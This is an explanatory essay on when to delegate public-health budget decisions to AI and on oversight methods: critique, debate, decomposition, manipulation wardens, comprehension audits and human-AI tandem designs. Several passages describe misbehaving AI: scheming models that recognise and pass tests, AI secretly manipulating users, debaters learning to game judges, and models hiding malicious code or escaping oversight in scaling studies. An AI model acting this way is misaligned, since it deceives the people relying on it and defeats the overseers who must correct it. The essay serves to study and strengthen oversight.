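$$S^{\mu_{\text{AI}}}(D_{\text{AI}}) \le S^{\mu_{\text{self}}}(D_{\text{self}}).$$

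Accuracy and alignment determine which proposals the AI accepts. Reach determines $\mu_{\text{AI}}$, the proposals it faces in the first place.

### The same values with more power

In a hypothetical case, one point represents 1,000 years of healthy life, or an amount of comfort the public would value equally. When officials decide alone, each proposed programme is equally likely to gain 6 points or lose 4. They can't tell which will fail, so they accept them all and gain an average of 1 point per programme.

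The AI finds better proposals, which are equally likely to gain 20 points or lose 4. It can't tell which will fail either, and it has a serious value error, because it gives no weight to care for the dying. One proposal in four is for such care, and the AI rejects all of these. Its loss consists of the failures it accepts and the successes it rejects:

$$L = \tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac12 \cdot 4 + \tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac12 \cdot 20 = 4.$$

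Its gain is $\tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac12 \cdot 20 = 7.5$, so its score is −3.5. The officials' score is $2 - 3 = -1$, so they should delegate despite the misalignment.

Now suppose the same AI can also close existing services, and one decision in five is whether to close a hospice. Each closure frees money worth 2 points and destroys care worth 32. The AI counts only the 2 points, so it closes every hospice.

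| Who decides | Loss | Gain | Score | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| AI, new programmes only | 4 | 7.5 | −3.5 | 6 |
| AI, can also close services | 9.2 | 6 | 3.2 | −1.2 |

The AI's values haven't changed, but they can now do far more harm. When it controlled only new programmes, it could neglect the dying only by giving them nothing extra. Now it can also close hospices. Officials could prevent most of the added harm by forbidding this, and they can enforce that rule without understanding any of the AI's other decisions.

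An agent's wider range of options can also be a reason to delegate to it. In another of the paper's examples, two people have identical beliefs and values, but one can open two additional boxes with only good contents. This alone improves the score from −0.11 to −1.57, where lower is better. Herrmann and colleagues point out that delegating can make sense even when the agent is trying to hurt you, if its worst option is better for you than your best.

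### When the score misleads

In the hospice example, the score and the average payoff lead to the same choice, but in other cases they may not. The loss already includes every missed gain, so also subtracting the accepted gains counts gains twice and favours deciders who accept more gambles.

In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −$400, $25, $100 or $225. The average is −$12.50, so she would leave it shut. For $50, Bob will learn one amount that the box doesn't contain and then decide for her whether to open it. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that Alice should delegate. Yet the outcomes listed in their appendix add up to a loss of $25 over 12 equally likely cases, or about $2 per case, even though the fee is deducted only when Bob opens the box. Alice cares only about her average winnings, so she would do better to leave the box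 shut without hiring Bob. Comparing average payoffs directly avoids this problem and keeps the valuable part of the framework, which is how it weighs competence and reach against misalignment.

Averages also depend on how people group their decisions. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies AI delegates that act without review. People can't see everything relevant about a case, so they treat cases that look alike as one category and delegate the whole category if they expect the AI to do better on average. Suppose the AI beats officials by 2 points on nine drug decisions out of ten and does 30 points worse on the tenth. On average it does 1.2 points worse, so officials who can't tell these decisions apart should keep all of them. If they discover that the bad decisions all concern drugs for children, they can keep those and delegate the rest, gaining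 2 points on each delegated decision without any improvement in the AI.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that organisations with a lot to lose don't delegate to an AI based only on how well they expect it to perform on average, because one bad failure can outweigh many small gains. They also want a margin of safety for what they don't know about the AI.

### Deferring on almost everything

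In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (Redwood Research, 2026), Ryan Greenblatt considers having AIs do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, managing outside dangers and making strategic decisions. Greenblatt thinks deferring in a rush would be extremely risky and having more time would be far better. But AI developers may not get more time if rivals are also building dangerous systems, and people may be unable to keep very capable AIs under control.

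Greenblatt would defer to AIs only slightly more capable than the job requires. Weaker AIs are easier to oversee and less likely to scheme, that is, to pretend to share people's goals while secretly working against them. They would probably be fast enough, since AIs no smarter than top human experts might run more than 30 times faster. They could then take the time to work out whether to trust smarter successors.

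Greenblatt's target is AIs that match top human experts in safety research and in judgement, including on confusing conceptual problems and strategic choices that get little feedback. They should be well calibrated and avoid motivated reasoning. The baseline for alignment is a group of relatively virtuous human safety researchers. The AIs must make an honest effort on work that nobody can check, must not seek power, and must be corrigible, which includes letting people modify them or shut them down through an official process. These properties must hold through the equivalent of a decade or two of human work, done by perhaps hundreds of thousands of copies.

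The first AIs need not be perfect if they are good enough to make their successors better aligned and wiser. Greenblatt calls this condition the Basin of Good Deference and is fairly confident that something like it exists, but is unsure how hard it is to reach. Each generation could also be worse than the last. An AI with slightly poor judgement might approve a successor whose judgement is slightly worse, and people who can't evaluate either AI would mistake the decline for steady progress.

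Greenblatt proposes several kinds of test:

- Developers could test an AI in a field that people already understand well, such as string theory, after removing the known results from its training data.
- They could give it smaller pieces of the real work, or ask it to reproduce research that safety organisations have never published.
- They could offer it easy opportunities to misbehave.
- They could deliberately weaken human supervision during training, measure how much worse the AI behaves on tasks that better-equipped people can still check, and extrapolate to tasks that nobody can check.

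A health service could borrow the idea of removing known results by training an AI only on data from before 1996, asking it to forecast the effects of the treatments available then, and comparing its forecasts with what happened over the next thirty years. This would be a good test for factual errors only.

Long tests are feasible because an AI working at 50 times human speed does a year of human work in about a week. But people might need years to judge that work, which Greenblatt considers the main difficulty. The plan also assumes that developers have already ruled out scheming and anything else that would make the tests misleading. That is a large assumption, since current models often recognise tests and a scheming AI would be careful to pass them.

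### Why people keep the long-run decisions

Even after deferring this much, Greenblatt would have people decide how to govern the Earth in the long run and what to do with the resources of space. The AIs would deal with the immediate dangers, keep options open and hand power and resources back. The alternative is an "aligned sovereign", an AI that pursues good outcomes directly or acts on an idealised version of what humanity wants. Greenblatt thinks this adds difficulties and risks. For example, a mistake in such an AI's values could be permanent, whereas people could still correct a corrigible AI. A corrigible AI would have to interpret some value-laden ideas, such as what counts as manipulation, but Greenblatt hopes this is much easier than working out everything people would want on reflection.

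Practical work is hard to separate from value judgements. Greenblatt gives the example of an AI that lobbies a government and has to decide how much persuasion is acceptable. Control over information can also shift value judgements to the AI. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls information and takes the initiative. If the health service's AI offers ministers three budgets that all close the hospices, the ministers will sign one, but the AI will have decided on the closures. Ministers could reduce this problem by first choosing how much weight to give each priority, then having the AI build a budget around those weights.

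### Quantities that nobody can measure

Herrmann and colleagues' framework allows for uncertainty about the AI, but officials still have to put numbers on that uncertainty. Suppose that the AI limited to new programmes gains 6 points per decision if officials have understood it correctly, but that with probability $p$ it has a hidden flaw and loses 60. Delegating beats the officials' own 1 point if

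$$6(1-p) - 60p \ge 1,$$

which requires $p$ to be at most about 7.6%. If the flawed AI would lose 600 points, $p$ can be at most about 0.8%. Officials who can't evaluate the AI's decisions will struggle to tell 0.8% from 7.6%, and may not know how bad the worst case is either.

The payoffs are open to dispute. The 32 points assigned to the lost care in the hospice example were an assumption. If the right figure were 1 point, closing the hospices would be correct, and the officials, not the AI, would have made the value error. The framework measures alignment against the values of the people delegating. This makes sense for an AI meant to predict their judgements, but it is much less helpful when they are using the AI because their values may be mistaken.

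Officials who don't know $p$ can still use the calculation. Limiting what an AI can affect is often easier than measuring its alignment, and reducing the worst case from 600 points to 60 lets officials tolerate a risk about nine times greater. They may be able to make that reduction with spending caps and a list of services that the AI can't change.

People could also learn from experience when to defer. Herrmann and colleagues suggest treating delegation as a repeated choice, in which people sometimes delegate, sometimes decide for themselves, and gradually favour whichever works better. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) tests policies that adjust an AI's authority as evidence about its quality comes in. Quickly falling back on a validated process worked best when the AI was persistently poor, while a more sophisticated policy did better when the AI's quality was high, improving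 or unstable. The paper's historical test used market data, where results arrive quickly. Herrmann and colleagues accept that trial and error becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. It also cannot work if nobody can tell which decisions were mistakes.

### Whether anyone would notice in time

Officials can take a bigger chance on an AI if they can withdraw its authority later. Suppose that a sound AI would do 5 points a year better than the officials, a flawed one would do 20 points a year worse, and there is one chance in four that it is flawed. Delegating irrevocably for ten years has an expected value of

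$$\tfrac34 \cdot 50 - \tfrac14 \cdot 200 = -12.5.$$

Suppose that officials review the AI after one year and withdraw its authority if they find a flaw. If the review detects a flawed AI with probability $d$ and never rejects a sound one, the expected value is $-12.5 + 45d$. This is 32.5 for a perfect review, and it is positive only if the review catches more than about 28% of flawed AIs. If the review catches none, the right to withdraw adds nothing. Reversibility is therefore a poor substitute for evaluation, because people need some ability to evaluate the AI to know when to withdraw its authority.

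Officials need to be able to undo the AI's decisions as well as the delegation. They could take the budget away from the AI tomorrow, but they couldn't revive the patients who died without the cancer drug or quickly reassemble the staff of a closed hospice. Tomašev and colleagues recommend stricter limits for irreversible actions, such as deleting a database, than for reversible ones, such as drafting an email. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes that people approve limits in advance, and that an AI act alone only if its action is likely enough to fall within them. The required probability rises with the severity of the action, so it might be 90% for moving a small sum between clinics and 99.9% for closing a hospital. This works only if the probability is reliable. If the AI estimates it, the safeguard fails whenever the AI is confidently wrong.

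Organisations also tend to delegate more over time. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, warns that pressure for productivity drives this increase and makes it hard to reverse. It recommends that teams keep a register of what they have delegated and why, and that they treat giving work back to people as routine and free of stigma. For the health service, this would mean paying planners it doesn't strictly need.

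### What it costs to refuse

Refusing to delegate can also do harm. In the example with new programmes, officials who keep control lose an average of 5 points per decision, equivalent to 5,000 years of healthy life. Inaction can cause irreversible harm too, since an untreated hepatitis patient may develop liver cancer.

Greenblatt compares deference with the alternatives, arguing that people should keep working on safety as long as this helps more than giving the AIs extra time would. If too little time is left, it could make sense to defer even to AIs that are probably scheming. This reasoning is sound but dangerous in a race, because every developer who believes its rivals are more reckless has a reason to defer early, and the rivals may believe the same about that developer.

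A health service is in a better position, because refusing the AI's budget only means using another one. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) draws on work by Cass Sunstein and Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who treat delegation as one of several strategies for making hard decisions easier, along with following a rule and taking small steps. Officials could combine the last two by putting hospices off limits and moving 5% of the budget to the AI's allocation each year. This would limit the damage from a bad plan, but a good plan would take twenty years to take full effect, and some of the people it could have saved from liver cancer would fall ill before then.

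## Using AI to help people evaluate AI decisions

Officials who can't judge an AI's health budget as a whole may still be able to judge an argument about it, a possible flaw in it or one small part of it. Another AI can make the argument, point out the flaw or pick out the part. Most work on scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors, builds on this idea. Researchers hope it will let people check something like a budget quickly, as they already can with a proposed solution to a 3-SAT puzzle.

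### Critique

A critic is an AI that looks for faults in another AI's work. In the health service, it might report that the forecast for the blood-pressure programme assumes nine patients in ten will still be taking their tablets after five years, and attach three studies in which most patients had stopped. An official with no training in epidemiology can look up the assumption, read the studies and ask for a new forecast. That might take an afternoon, but finding the fault without the critic could take weeks.

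Scientific peer review is a demanding test for AI critics. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 expert scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. They credited some AI reviews with good points that the human reviewers had missed. But one comment on an AI's criticism reads "I am not an expert in this analysis procedure, but this critique seems reasonable". A critique is supposed to replace a hard judgement with an easier one, but this reader couldn't judge the critique either.

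AI critics also raise false alarms. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial of AI reviews at a large AI conference. Participants valued the AI for catching technical errors that human reviewers had overlooked, but they also complained of nitpicking, excessive length and misreadings. If a critic lists forty faults in a health budget and most are trivial or wrong, officials have to evaluate the critique as well as the budget. Better tools can help. In a short controlled study, people using *ExCritique* (2026), a visual interface for examining AI-generated explanations, found more faulty explanations than people using a simpler tool.

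A critique also directs its readers' attention. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same AI critique of a paper gave that paper scores of 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four scores for one paper are weak evidence, but the narrower spread is what one would expect if all four readers focused on the issues raised in the critique. If a critique leaves out hospices, the officials who read it may not think of them either.

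An AI critic may make the same mistakes as the AI it critiques. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly errors correlated on a large set of questions about AI safety. The correlation was 0.60 between Claude Sonnet and Gemini, two AI models from different developers, and 0.41 between a model and a committee of three people. The correlation is presumably even higher between two copies of the same AI.

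### Debate

In a debate, two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which one is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method in 2018, on the premise that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly.

Suppose the health service's AI proposes moving money from the cancer drug to hepatitis treatment. One debater says the hepatitis programme will prevent 3,000 liver cancers by 2056. The other replies that this figure includes people who would have been treated anyway. The first says there are hardly any such people, and the second points to a register showing that 40% of the patients already have appointments. The officials judging the debate can't yet check the forecast for 2056, but they can check the register. Each exchange narrows the disagreement until it depends on something the judge can check.

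Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review earlier experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They report that debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. When the debaters had no such extra information, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge without one.

In their own experiments with 507 people, Carro and colleagues gave the debaters no privileged information. The questions were about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the judges began with a false belief about the topic, for instance that supersonic airliners had never existed. Each judge chose between two narrower claims, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

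The judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after the debates. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so most of the gain came from undoing the judges' misconceptions, which left them a little better than chance. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, judges questioned a single AI that argued for one answer, and their accuracy went from 51% to 49%.

Consultancy is a weak baseline, however, because the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) suggests a fairer comparison with an AI that is free to argue for the answer it would endorse. If such an AI is right 90% of the time, judges will score far above 58% by simply believing it. Debate is most useful to people who don't know whether their AI adviser is honest.

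Pooling several people's verdicts after the debate was more accurate than relying on one person's. Accuracy reached 65% when Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts and gave confident judges more weight. Letting people discuss the debate before giving a final answer did not improve accuracy. Among everyone who had read a debate, including the discussion groups, 61% were right, compared with 75% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. But only 28% of the judgements met that threshold, so the health service would need another way to settle the rest.

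AI judges would be cheaper than people, but their results were inconsistent. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although the fall may be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also had panels of seven AI judges discuss the debates. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personas, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Whether the better argument wins evidently depends heavily on who the judges are.

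This is a bigger danger if developers train AIs through debate and reward whichever debater wins, because the AIs may learn to exploit the judge's biases instead of finding the truth. Carro and colleagues cite one study in which training against a weaker AI judge improved mathematical accuracy but also taught the debaters to game the judge.

### Breaking a decision into parts

Decomposition divides a decision that nobody can evaluate into smaller questions that people can check. The case for the hepatitis programme might depend on how many people are infected, what share of them will accept treatment, how often treatment works, how many untreated patients develop liver cancer, and what each course of treatment costs. A statistician can check the number of infections, a liver specialist how often treatment works, and an accountant the costs. An AI can list the questions, find the relevant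 documents and combine the answers.

If the decision rests on 20 parts and reviewers judge each one correctly 95% of the time, they have about a 36% chance ($0.95^{20}$) of judging all of them correctly, assuming that their errors are independent. Repeating the checks helps. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes between a check that itself lets a false claim through and a check that the person carries out wrongly. If each failure happens at most 10% of the time, a false claim passes one check at most 20% of the time and three independent checks at most 0.8% of the time. But the checks are not independent if a reviewer misunderstands what "infected" means in the register, because the reviewer will make the same mistake all three times.

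Some parts remain hard to judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* observes that such methods assume one person can answer each small question clearly and correctly, when experts may well disagree. In the health service, one such question might be how far a drug trial in Egypt applies to patients in Scotland. Decomposition is still useful if this question is easier to judge than the whole budget. The paper also warns that uncertainty can be correlated across pieces of research. If the forecasts for ten treatments all use the same population projection, a mistake in the projection affects all ten, and checking the rest of each forecast will not reveal it.

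As with any long argument, the list may also leave out something important, such as what happens to hospice nurses after their wards close.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of different kinds of help, in a study of fact-checking. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given users in late 2023 and early 2024, and trained raters had already established which sentences were accurate. Ordinary online workers and an AI then judged the same sentences. The AI split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual workers.

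Jain and colleagues ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and treated the level of agreement among its usable answers as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where this was lowest, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and people did better than it did. These were the cases worth giving to people, so the main question was what help to give with them. Separate groups of workers saw different parts of the AI's output:

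| What people saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two full cases, one for each verdict | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

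(The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row.) Other groups saw the quotations with the reasoning but no verdict, the verdict alone, or versions that included the AI's confidence. None of these significantly improved overall accuracy.

Search results with quotations were the only help that made people more accurate when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict made people much more accurate when the AI was right but much less accurate when it was wrong. This automation bias persisted despite repeated on-screen warnings that the AI might be mistaken. It also persisted when workers were offered a bonus equal to their hourly pay for 80% accuracy.

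The debate condition had the opposite problem. People weren't misled when the AI was wrong, but they also didn't benefit when it was right, so they may have ignored it. Jain and colleagues point out that the AI had no training in arguing both sides and that the debates were twice as long as any other form of help. Each debate was also a single exchange in which neither side could answer the other, so this is a poor test of how well debate can work.

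When the AI handled the sentences it was confident about and people shown quotations voted on the rest, the combination was 91.3% accurate, better than the AI alone. In a later round, after the workers had more practice, their unaided accuracy had risen to 82.7% and the quotations no longer helped. Showing them the full output with the AI's confidence now made them significantly less accurate than giving them no help.

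For the health service, this suggests giving reviewers the studies on how long patients take their tablets and letting them reach a conclusion before they see the AI's. The AI would still influence them, because it selects the studies.

The newer experiment by Shi and colleagues is more discouraging. In it, 416 people answered 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. One form of help showed three possible answers in random order, each with a short rationale. In the other, a kind of decomposition, the AI divided the task, suggested answers to the parts it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

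Neither kind of help changed the overall accuracy of three-person committees much. It was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with the three answers and 64.5% with the divided task. But on questions the AI had got wrong when working alone, accuracy fell from about 36% to between 21% and 22% with either kind of help. People became better at agreeing with the AI when it was right, but worse at an overseer's main job of correcting it when it was wrong. They also recognised fewer unsafe plans, with accuracy on detailed ones falling from 90% to 81% with the three answers and 85% with the divided task.

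Two results suggest why. On a set of questions about deception, when the AI's preferred answer was wrong but one of its alternatives was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. On another set, the AI filled in 96% of the supposedly separate parts, so people were mostly approving its work. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparisons don't prove the help caused the decline. Even so, an organisation that measures only its reviewers' average accuracy could introduce such a tool, see a small improvement and not notice that its reviewers had stopped catching the AI's mistakes.

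### When the overseer is much weaker

All these methods should become harder to use as the AI pulls further ahead of its overseers. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model this as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch misbehaviour, and a more capable Houdini, which tries to get away with it. Each player has an Elo rating, the measure of skill used in chess. If the ratings at a particular game are $E_G$ and $E_H$, the Guard wins with probability

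$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

Equally rated players each win half the time, and a Guard 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

Skill at the game depends on general ability, but not always to the same extent. A player below some level of ability can't play at all, and above some higher level, extra ability doesn't help, as with two perfect players of noughts and crosses. Engels and colleagues assume that skill rises linearly with general ability between these levels, and the slope can differ for Guards and Houdinis. In their debate game, more capable judges did better but more capable debaters did not, which is good for oversight. In a game where one model hid malicious behaviour in a program and another inspected the code, general ability helped the model hiding the behaviour more than the inspector.

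People could also chain overseers together. A trusted AI checks one slightly more capable than itself, which then checks the next, and so on. Every check has to succeed. If general ability raises both players' ratings point for point, the chance that a chain of $n$ checks succeeds is

$$P(n) = \left(1 + 10^{(b + \Delta/n)/400}\right)^{-n},$$

where $\Delta$ is the total gap in general ability and $b$ is the Houdini's advantage over a Guard of equal ability. Suppose that the gap is 800 points and the game favours the Guard by 400, so $b = -400$. A single check succeeds 9% of the time, two checks 25%, four 33% and eight 27%. Adding links makes each one easier but gives the chain more places to break. If the game favours neither side, chaining doesn't help at all: one check succeeds 1% of the time and two succeed slightly less often.

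Engels and colleagues calculated the best chain with a total gap of 400 points for each of their four games. The Guards' chance of success was 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% in the search for malicious code and 9.4% in a simulated attempt by an AI to escape its developer. A judge who guesses will win half the time in debate, so that result is not much better than the others. The chances of success generally fell further as the gap grew.

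These percentages shouldn't be taken as forecasts, because the models are long out of date and were role-playing, and the measure of general ability came from users' votes on chatbot answers. The calculation also treats the links as independent, but if every AI in the chain undervalues care for the dying, each will approve the next. The lasting lesson is that people can sometimes change the rules of the game when they can't improve the Guard. For example, a health service could refuse to fund any programme whose forecast lacks a source that officials can open. This would make unsupported claims harder to hide, even if the officials were no better at evaluating forecasts.

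### Testing whether people understand

A person with excellent tools may still approve work without understanding it. This is already happening in AI research. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) report in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that AI writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They quote an Anthropic employee who admits to days of having "no idea what I've been up to". In the open-source AI projects they examined, human comments per thousand lines of reviewed code fell by more than half between early 2024 and mid-2026.

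The proposed remedy resembles the oral examination for a doctorate. Independent auditors choose a piece of research, study it, then call in the people responsible at short notice. Those people spend up to about 90 minutes explaining what the work does, why they designed it that way, how it can fail and what the results mean. They may use AI to find and display documents but not to answer questions. Each important aspect needs at least one person who understands it. The standard is strictest for design, code and process. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does if the whole field doesn't know.

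The result is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the organisation must pause any release that depends on the team's work until the team shows that it understands that work. Repeated failures can lead to the withdrawal of systems already released. Individuals face no punishment, so they have less reason to bluff.

As with spot checks on decisions, auditing a random sample of projects is enough to reveal a widespread problem. If a quarter of all projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance.

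Nobody has yet tried this in a frontier AI company, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the grading standards are immature. The audits also measure understanding rather than correctness, so a team could pass by explaining a bad idea well. Their most important effect may be to limit what an organisation can delegate. If officials can't explain the AI's decision to close a clinic, the closure would have to wait until somebody can, even if it is right. If nobody can ever understand the AI's reasons, the audit would block the decision permanently. That is a serious drawback when managing a health budget, but it may be acceptable when building a more powerful AI.

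### An adviser on the user's side

An AI may also manipulate ministers who discuss the budget with it. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tests a second AI, the warden, that reads the conversation and privately warns the user about suspected manipulation. The warden can't block or change what the first AI writes.

In the experiment, 120 people made four decisions after talking to an AI: which candidate to hire, which fund to invest in, which business strategy to present, and how much access to their files to give a coding assistant. In two of the four conversations, the AI secretly tried to get the person to make a worse choice. It succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The warden was a weaker model than the manipulator. It helped least in the hiring task, where the improvement could have been due to chance.

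Simulations with AIs in place of the users gave similar results across 14 scenarios. Manipulators succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with one as capable as the manipulator. This is among the more hopeful findings about weak overseers, because noticing manipulation seems to take less ability than doing it well.

The warden also gave false warnings about honest AIs, and in those conversations people made the appropriate choice 8.6 percentage points less often. Whether this is a good bargain depends on how common manipulation is. If a bad decision costs the same in either case and manipulation occurs in a share $m$ of conversations, the warden does more good than harm when

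$$35.0\,m > 8.6\,(1-m),$$

which requires $m$ to be above about 20%. If only one conversation in 100 involves manipulation, a successful manipulation would have to do about 24 times as much damage as a false warning. That is plausible for a minister deciding whether to close hospices, but not for somebody choosing a restaurant. The calculation is a little unfair to the warden, because some people who heeded a false warning chose a sensible compromise, such as sending the coding assistant one file instead of opening a whole folder.

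The type of false alarm is more worrying for a health service. In the hiring task, the warden tended to flag honest discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as an attempt to steer the user. An honest account of a health budget consists largely of such trade-offs.

### Questions without an answer key

Nearly all of these experiments, like those on overriding AI decisions, scored people against known answers. Jain and colleagues note that such answers may be impossible to obtain for moral questions. Even Wachowiak and colleagues could tell manipulation from good advice only because they had decided in advance which choice was worse.

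A debate about the budget could settle every fact and leave only the question of how much a month of comfort is worth compared with a month of extra life. A judge who then picks a winner is expressing a preference, which the winning debater may have guessed. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) tested AI debates on subjective questions and found that models tended to argue for positions that suited the judge described to them, even when those positions contradicted the models' earlier answers. When the debaters spoke in turn, the second had a significant advantage. An official could leave such a debate more confident in an opinion that nobody had seriously challenged.

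Critics can still help by finding inconsistencies. If the AI discounts future benefits at 3.5% for vaccines and 1.5% for hip replacements without giving a reason, something is wrong whatever the right rate is. Decomposition can separate the weights from the forecasts, so people can see which disagreements more evidence could resolve.

AI might also help people agree on the weights. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the Habermas Machine, a system that looks for common ground in a group. Each person writes an opinion. The system drafts many group statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and holds a simulated election to choose which to show. Members then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it. People endorsed its statements more than those of human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

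Endorsement is a reasonable measure when there is no correct answer, but people can endorse a statement because it is vague. Everyone might approve of "proper support for the dying" without agreeing to spend more on it, so a health service would have to ask people how much they would spend. The mediator can also distort the result. The Habermas Machine at first represented majority and minority opinions in proportion, but gave minorities too much weight after it processed their criticisms.

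Tessler and colleagues compare this with the American system for allocating donated kidneys, which took 20 years of consultation to reform. Doctors and patients' groups widely praised the new formula, which weighs ten factors. If citizens could agree on the weights for a health budget in a similar way, officials would only have to check that the AI had applied them.

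## Tandem decision making

In tandem decision making, a human and an AI each contribute a judgement to the same decision, and neither automatically approves the other's. In one form, the person makes the decision separately and compares answers with the AI instead of evaluating the AI's decision.

The term "tandem decision making" has no settled definition, and its origin is unclear. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, an early research agenda, uses "in tandem" for a different idea, noting in its discussion of ethics that designers must often consider conflicting objectives together. It mentions Nick Bostrom's suggestion that subagents representing those objectives could vote, as in a parliament, but these subagents are all parts of one AI. The Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017) has headings for oversight, corrigibility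 and "ethical ensembles", but none for decisions that a human and an AI make together.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, credit Puranam with proposing in 2021 that humans and AI judge the same case independently and then pool their answers. They also draw on the economists Sah and Stiglitz, who in 1986 compared organisations where every decision-maker must approve a proposal with those where one approval is enough.

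A tandem design escapes the delegation dilemma only if the human's contribution improves outcomes and delegating is still worthwhile after the organisation has paid for that contribution.

### Both must agree

In the simplest design, the AI and a person each judge a proposal without seeing the other's answer, and the organisation acts only if both say yes. Suppose that the AI answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, the person answers 70% correctly, and their errors are independent. They give the same answer with probability

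$$0.95 \times 0.70 + 0.05 \times 0.30 = 0.68.$$

The person and the AI agree in 68% of cases, and their shared answer is then right 97.8% of the time (0.665/0.68). When they disagree, the AI is right 89% of the time, so disagreement is a bad reason to side with the person. Disagreements are still worth a second look because they contain 70% of the AI's errors.

Suppose a health service considers 1,000 new programmes, half of them good. The AI alone would approve 475 good programmes and 25 bad ones. If the AI and the human must both approve a programme, the health service approves an average of 332.5 good programmes and 7.5 bad ones. Requiring both approvals therefore avoids 17.5 bad programmes but gives up 142.5 good ones. This is worthwhile only if a bad programme does more than eight times as much harm as a good one does good. If 95% of the proposals were good, the harm would have to be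 about 155 times the good.

Requiring the human and the AI to agree makes sense for closing a hospice, where a mistake is hard to undo and waiting does relatively little harm. It makes much less sense for approving a hepatitis treatment, because patients may develop liver cancer while the two disagree.

The opposite rule, acting on a yes from either, suits cases where inaction is the greater danger. At the same accuracies, a hospital that recalls a patient whenever the AI or a radiologist suspects a tumour misses only 1.5% of tumours, but it also recalls 33.5% of healthy patients.

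Requiring agreement doesn't save much time if the person judges everything. The AI could go first, and the person could review only the 500 programmes it approved, but the person would then know the AI's answer and might defer to it. Mixing in some programmes the AI rejected would hide its answer but add some work.

### A second person settles disagreements

Berger and colleagues propose the hybrid confirmation tree for cases where somebody has to choose an answer. One person and the AI judge the case independently. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides. At least one person therefore approves each final decision.

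If each person is right with probability $p$, the AI is right with probability $m$ and all errors are independent, the tree's accuracy is

$$pm + p^2(1-m) + (1-p)mp.$$

The three terms cover the ways to get the right answer: the first person and the AI are both right, both people are right and the AI is wrong, or the AI and the second person are right and the first person is wrong. A majority vote among three people, in which the third votes only if the first two disagree, makes a useful comparison:

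| Who decides | AI right 95% of the time | AI right 75% of the time | People needed per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 70% | 70% | 1 |
| AI alone | 95% | 75% | 0 |
| Majority of three people | 78.4% | 78.4% | 2.42 |
| Confirmation tree | 88.9% | 80.5% | 1.32 or 1.40 |

The tree does better than any of the alternatives with the weaker AI. But it is less accurate than the stronger AI alone, so in that case the health service is paying for human work that makes its decisions worse.

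The reason is that the AI's answer loses only when two people independently reject it. In 1,000 cases, two people will reject the stronger AI's answer about 110 times, and they will be right in only 24.5 of them. They will reject the weaker AI's answer about 190 times and be right in 122.5 of them. In general, the tree beats the AI alone only if two people who agree with each other are more likely to be right than the AI is, or

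$$m < \frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2}.$$

If people are right 70% of the time, the right-hand side is 84.5%. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the people would need to be right more than about 81% of the time.

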